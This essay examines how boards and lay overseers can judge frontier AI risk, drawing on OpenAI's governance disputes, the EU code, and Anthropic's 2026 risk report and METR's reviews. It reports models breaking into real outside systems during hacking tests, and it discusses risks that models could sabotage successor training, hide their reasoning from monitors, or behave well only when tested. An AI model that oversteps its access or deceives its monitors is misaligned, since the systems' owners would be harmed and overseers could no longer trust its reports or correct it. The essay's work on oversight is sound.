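Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter see this as part of a pattern. Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors had the power to protect its social mission against its owner, Unilever. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors likewise achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while they and several leading safety researchers left.

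This is a reasonable warning to directors who plan to use a drastic power without first winning over the people it would affect, but it is a weaker argument against such bodies in general. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had one, including Anthropic, whose trust has not yet faced a similar test. OpenAI also ended up with a safety committee whose powers two attorneys general helped define, and it might not have one if the 2023 crisis had drawn less attention to its board.

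### Can staff and evaluators reach the overseers?

OpenAI's committee hears mainly from the company's leaders, so it needs other sources to check what they say. The obvious ones are the company's safety researchers and outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A dispute in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely the researchers and evaluators can talk to each other.

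On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

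Both sides could be sincere. A company has to protect some information even from evaluators it trusts, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to do the job well. Whoever is right, other staff will say less if they think a frank conversation with METR could get them fired, and the evaluators' reports will become less useful to the committee.

The committee could look into this without any knowledge of AI. Its members could read the investigation, hear from the three researchers, and ask METR whether staff had become more guarded since October. They could also ask whether the company had enforced the same rules when someone shared similar information for a commercial reason. Seligman, as a lawyer, may be better at this than either of the AI researchers.

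A more lasting remedy would be to let safety staff and evaluators speak to the committee with no manager present. OpenAI's committee already meets safety staff regularly, which puts it in a better position than Boeing's directors, who had no reliable way to hear safety concerns before the 737 MAX crashes. But managers should not choose which staff the committee meets.

### Other companies and the European code

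Most other leading developers have nothing similar. Google DeepMind has relied on councils of its own senior staff to review its models. They have plenty of expertise but are not independent of the company. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI, then closed it about a week later after employees objected to one of its members. Meta's Oversight Board is independent and has many lay members, but it rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram and cannot stop the release of an AI model. Gioino reports that when Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI and founded their own AI companies, neither gave an outside body the power to override investors.

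The European Union's AI Act sets rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company should make a committee of its board, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing how it manages the most serious risks. An executive should monitor those risks and should not also run the parts of the business that create them. The company should give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum number of AI experts or lay members, so board committees like Anthropic's and OpenAI's could both satisfy it.

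The code also covers whether bad news reaches the people in charge. It lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and people using internal reporting channels. A board could ask every quarter how many staff say this and how many use the channels. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true. METR is not a public authority, so a researcher who tells its evaluators too much may not be covered.

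## Which judgments in an AI release decision need expertise

Under the European code, companies decide how many AI experts sit on the committee that oversees their most serious risks. The right number depends on what the committee has to judge. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 and METR's review of it that October are a useful example to work through, because the company and the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about why.

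### The risk report and the review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models the company was using on 15 July. It deals with three dangers: misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions; models that speed up AI research; and models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

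The worry about misalignment is mainly about sabotage inside the company. A model that does much of the company's work could tamper with the training of its successor, or with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic's argument that this is unlikely to lead to catastrophe goes roughly as follows:

1. The models probably can't do much harm in secret.
2. The misalignment that the company knows about is unlikely to cause great harm.
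3. Severe misalignment that the company has missed, and that affects everything a model does, is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on earlier models, on training runs that staff designed to go wrong, on how it trained the current models, and on its tests.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations should also do little harm on average.
5. If the company is wrong about any of this, monitoring and other barriers would probably stop the harm.

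Anthropic thinks the barriers are likely to stop a model whose misalignment is known or occasional, but only somewhat likely to stop one whose misalignment is hidden and pervasive, which is the case where it would need them most. It also admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities could change suddenly.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

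Something similar had happened in the spring, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

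To see why the reasons matter, suppose that a catastrophe happens only if a model is able to cause one, the model is inclined to, and the safeguards fail. The risk is then the product of the three probabilities.

| Who is estimating | Model is able | Model is inclined | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who trusts the training and safeguards | 50% | 2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Someone who trusts only the limits on ability | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% |

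The two estimates agree exactly, but if the next model is certain to be capable of causing a catastrophe, the first rises to 0.4% and the second to 10%. A board that had noticed only the agreement would not expect this gap. This matters now because METR's staff have since found that models' research abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

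### Ten questions for a board

At Anthropic, executives normally make the final decision. Suppose instead that a board had the risk report and METR's review and had to decide whether to release a slightly more capable model. It would have to answer questions like these.

| Question | Kind of judgment | Does it need domain expertise? | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would these tests detect misalignment if it were there? | Technical validity | Yes | Mock jurors often missed confounds and biased experimenters |
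| Is the model still too limited to cause a catastrophe? | Technical validity | Yes | Research training helped people to judge studies, while judges' long experience of evidence did not |
| Do Anthropic and METR agree for the same reasons? | Credibility | In part | Arizona jurors asked experts what their conclusions rested on |
| Where they differ, whom should the board believe? | Credibility | In part | Malpractice juries may favour the doctor when they can't resolve a technical dispute |
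| What did the company leave out, and who didn't see it? | Process | In part | The surveillance judges could have exposed a false report by checking three phone numbers |
| Did the company keep its own rules? | Process | Mostly not | Finding fertility clinics' missing forms took a check of the files, not embryology |
| Can staff with bad news reach the board? | Process | No | Boeing's board included an aerospace engineer but had no reliable way to hear about safety problems |
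| Who gains from a yes? | Process | No | Directors without social ties to the chief executive were stricter about pay |
| How much risk to the public is acceptable? | Acceptability | In part | Large US banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the crisis |
| Will the people affected understand what the company tells them? | Disclosure | Mostly not | Lay members of ethics committees talked more about consent forms when they had no assigned application |

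Only two of the ten judgments directly require expertise, but several of the others depend on those two. A board can't weigh a risk without some idea of its size, and it can't tell how large the risk is if the tests don't work.

A lay member should not try to answer the question about tests without a specialist. Anthropic's staff deliberately trained models to misbehave, to learn how misalignment might arise and whether staff would notice it. A lay member could reasonably ask how many of the planted problems the tests caught. But a model made to misbehave on purpose may differ from one that went wrong by accident, and only a specialist can say how. If the model can detect that it is being tested, a long list of good results may show only that it behaves well in tests.

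A lay member can more easily compare the two reviewers' reasons. They can see that METR's review relies on the model's limited capabilities, and ask how much more capable the new model is. An expert has to answer, but the question is still useful because specialists who already know why they think the risk is low may not ask whether their colleagues have the same reason.

### Rules that anyone can check

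A lay member can check some of Anthropic's promises with little more than a calendar. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report to describe its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. The August report was published on 14 August and covers models up to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier, so the company kept the rule. The next report is due within six months, by mid-February 2027.

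A lay member can also compare the terms of different reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR changed only some wording and a point of method after Anthropic commented. Anthropic had shared more for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), including redacted and unredacted drafts. The terms have since improved. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since October, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

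The veto would have broken the policy if the October review had been a full external review, because reviewers in a full review may publish anything except confidential information. But unless the trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic has to commission one only if it has concluded that its models have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether the company followed its rule can therefore depend on a technical judgment about what its models can do, which the company makes itself.

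Conflicts of interest are easier to judge. The policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, or who are related to, living with or in a romantic relationship with someone who works there. It also says that a reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. A lay member could go through this list in an afternoon, and might notice that it omits old friends and former colleagues. At large American companies, such ties were associated with higher pay and fewer dismissals for chief executives. AI safety is a small field, and many of its leading people have worked together.

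The risk report assesses whether AI models like Anthropic's Claude are misaligned, and it includes Claude's own review of that assessment. The review may contain good criticisms, but a misaligned model would have a reason to approve of the report. A board member doesn't need a computer science degree to see that the board should give Claude's approval little weight.

### When a missing fact matters

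A process check becomes much harder when the overseer has to judge whether an omission is material, meaning it could change the release decision. Anthropic's reports contain some omissions that look small but matter, and others that look alarming but may not.

In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

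The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters here because doubling the rate of AI progress is one way to cross the company's threshold, and crossing it can make a full outside review compulsory. A lay member who had read the policy could work that out.

A lay member would find it harder to tell which kind of doubling the company meant. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, which would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). That is much more demanding than doubling each researcher's productivity, because researchers also have to wait for computers and experiments. A lay member who confused the two could raise a false alarm or be reassured by a figure that measures the wrong thing.

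The February report had a different problem. Anthropic asked some of its staff whether the model could do their work, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no. Statistically, this was probably a minor slip. Suppose the survey had 20 people and all of them said no. At 95% confidence, up to 13.9% of all staff might still think the model could do their work. With 19 answers, the limit is 14.6%. But if the missing person would have said yes, the limit rises to about 22%, and the company can no longer say that nobody surveyed thought so. METR was more concerned that the survey was small and its questions crude. A lay member would be less likely to notice those problems than the missing answer.

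Some omissions from a risk report would look harmless to anyone without technical training. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several training problems that Anthropic disclosed, including one that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading. Researchers read a model's reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave those signs out, which makes reading the reasoning a weaker safeguard. To a lay member, grading the reasoning would sound like a teacher marking a pupil's working as well as the answer, so they would have had no reason to ask about it if Anthropic had left it out of its report.

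Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that the public version left out, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A board sees the full report, so its lay members would have seen the same examples, but they might have taken them for isolated mishaps.

Anthropic considers a public report significantly redacted if it leaves out what "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the risk. Its board and its trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Four trustees who are not AI researchers therefore have to predict what an AI researcher would think. The sensible course is to show an AI researcher the redacted and unredacted versions and ask whether anything important was left out.

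METR has a partial solution to the problem of withheld evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. But METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know that it matters. A board could ask for a similar table of what its managers left out of their briefings, and have an outside expert mark the items that could change the decision.

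Other facts are missing because nobody has found them yet. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident in a batch that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

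Two of the best questions about Anthropic's search are simple: what did the first search leave out, and did the second find the incidents the company already knew about? Checking for known incidents is a good test of any search, and Anthropic's passed. But four known incidents are too few to show how often Claude would miss a subtler one, and a lay member would need help to judge whether it was wise to have Claude check transcripts of Anthropic's own models.

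Even people who read the report closely disagree about what was important in it. Most journalists led with the higher rating for misalignment, but The Next Web thought a disclosure about biological weapons was more serious. Anthropic had not run its biological weapons filters on 133 million chats with contractors over the eleven months to April 2026. Anyone can ask whether a safeguard is switched on everywhere, but judging how much danger its absence caused requires knowing who the contractors were, what they asked and how much the model could have helped them.

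### How much risk is too much

Whether a risk is acceptable is a question about values, and training in machine learning gives nobody special authority over it. But the answer depends on how likely the harm is, which lay members can't estimate. An estimate of "low" doesn't help them much, because it could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and a board might accept the second risk but not the first.

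One way to avoid this is for the board to decide how much risk it would accept before it hears the estimates. Suppose it settles on a limit of one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe, given what the public would gain from the model. It then asks several experts for their own estimates.

- If they range from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000, the board can say yes without deciding which expert is right.
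- If they range from one in 1,000 to one in 100, it should say no.
- If one expert says one in 50,000 and another says one in 1,000, the disagreement matters.

In the last case it is tempting to go with the expert whom most of the others support. But suppose that the board thinks there is a 90% chance that the optimist is right and a 10% chance that the pessimist is. The average risk is then

0.9 × 1/50,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.000118,

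or about one in 8,500, which is still over the limit. When the harm is very large, a small chance that the pessimist is right can decide the matter. A lay member can do this sum, though choosing the weights requires a credibility judgment.

If the board can't choose weights, it needs a rule about who has to prove what, because that rule determines the outcome when the experts are deadlocked. Choosing the rule is itself an acceptability judgment, and the board should do it before anyone knows which side the rule will favour. Otherwise the managers, who have a product to sell, will probably choose it.

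Anthropic already needs approval from its board and trust to use the argument that its models add little to a danger other companies create anyway. That argument mixes facts and values. To make it, the company must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', which is technical work. But a lay member can see a problem with the reasoning. If five companies each add a 0.2% risk, each can call its share small, but together they create a risk of about 1%. Whether a company may add its share because the others will is a moral question, on which a philosopher or a priest may be as useful as an engineer.

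Lay members also have less reason to want a release approved. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, points out that scientists outside the companies could suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from faster progress than the companies' employees do (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She expects that safety standards would balance speed and safety differently if such people had a say. Her argument is about outside scientists, but it applies equally to a board member with no shares.

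### How good are the experts?

If difficult questions should go to experts, it matters how often experts are right. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a similar task in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experts' labels showing which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that human judges would match the labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

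The human judges agreed with the labels 77% of the time, the same rate at which judges and juries agreed in Spencer's calculation for courts. That calculation would put the accuracy of the labels and of the human judges at about 87% each, or lower if they share mistakes such as a liking for fashionable methods. So an expert's opinion on a safety proposal is valuable, but one expert is not enough to settle a decision that could harm many people.

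A lay board may not be able to get reliable advice from an AI model instead. The best model in *TASTE* matched the labels 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing in a sample of only 92 pairs. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Models can also agree with one another without being right. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a small study in which people and AI models labelled research questions in astronomy. The two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, gave the same label only 41–44% of the time, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Two leading models from different companies agreed on 67 of 90 labels, but none of the models agreed closely with the humans. A board that consulted both models would probably be overconfident, for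 the reason Goldman gave about experts who learn from the same few sources.

Forecasting tournaments allow a more direct comparison of specialists and generalists, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts, including specialists in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants debated for months and had incentives to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's views much. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the typical AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

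Those forecasts can't be scored for decades, but the institute scored several others in 2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to AI results at least as good as the actual ones.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
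| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did clearly better, giving these results an average probability of about 25%, compared with the superforecasters' 10%, but they still thought each result unlikely. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the specialists' advantage may be limited to their own field. People who did well on the short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so a board can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term fears to share.

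Four results are limited evidence, since they all depend on the pace of AI progress, and specialists may have learned from them. But both groups underestimated that pace, which is the more dangerous error. METR thought the risk was low in July because the models were not yet capable enough, and specialists had failed to foresee how quickly models would improve. A board should therefore want any such reassurance to have an expiry date.

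Goldman advised trusting experts with good track records, but AI safety has few relevant records. Nobody has watched a hundred powerful AI systems to see which ones turned against their developers. Cotra writes that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are often too vague to confirm or refute. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence it saw in October had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Experts still know far more than lay members about how a test could fail, but their advantage is much smaller in estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the results.

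### What a lay member needs

Lay members need experts, but they can arrange to depend less on any one of them, especially the managers they oversee. Four kinds of help look useful. None of the evidence for them comes from an AI safety board, and only the first two have had anything close to a proper test.

| Help | What researchers have tested | What is inferred from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser whom the lay members choose | A tutorial taught mock jurors about DNA, but the chance to question experts made no clear difference | A standing adviser would help a board, as scientific panels helped the fertility regulator |
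| Reports from opposing experts | Mock jurors became more sceptical, but became better judges only when the expert demonstrated the flaws | Written replies from both sides would help a board in the same way |
| An assigned role | No experiment, though recorded ethics committees show that the role goes with what lay members say | Lay members would do best leading on process and disclosure |
| Private access to staff | No experiment | Boards would hear bad news sooner, judging by Theranos, Boeing and OpenAI |

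Anthropic says that since April 2026 its trustees have been able to ask for an outside review of a risk report, and that they must approve the company's choice of reviewers. But a review every few months can't replace an adviser they can call on the morning of a meeting. The adviser should also help them decide what to ask, because the jurors in Delaware who asked questions tended to be those who had studied more science.

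Opposing reports are useful only if the experts respond to each other. If METR says that the monitoring is weak and Anthropic says that it is adequate, the lay members hear two opinions and will probably trust both a little less. The board could ask METR for one example of misbehaviour that the monitoring missed, and ask Anthropic to explain how it would catch the next one. This resembles the visual demonstration that helped mock jurors to tell sound research from flawed research. The answers would also give the lay members something specific to follow up at the next meeting.

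A lay board member might take the lead on whether the company kept its rules, who gains, and what the public will be told. They should still be free to interrupt on everything else, since lay members of ethics committees spoke more when they had no assignment. No experiment has shown whether it helps to hear lay members' views on acceptable risk before the experts', but a board could alternate the order from one meeting to the next and compare the minutes.

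Access to staff may be the easiest to arrange at Anthropic. Under its policy, at least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and any of them can complain if the public version leaves out too much. Complaints about the executive in charge of the policy can go to a board member. But employees have to be willing to complain, and the dismissals at OpenAI in October may have made researchers elsewhere more careful.

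A lay member could go to the employees instead. Suppose 20 of the 200 employees think the report leaves out something important, but none has said so. If the lay member picks ten employees at random and talks to each alone, the chance of reaching at least one of the 20 is 66%. With twenty employees, it rises to 89%. The lay member may not understand the objection, but can take it to the adviser before the board votes.
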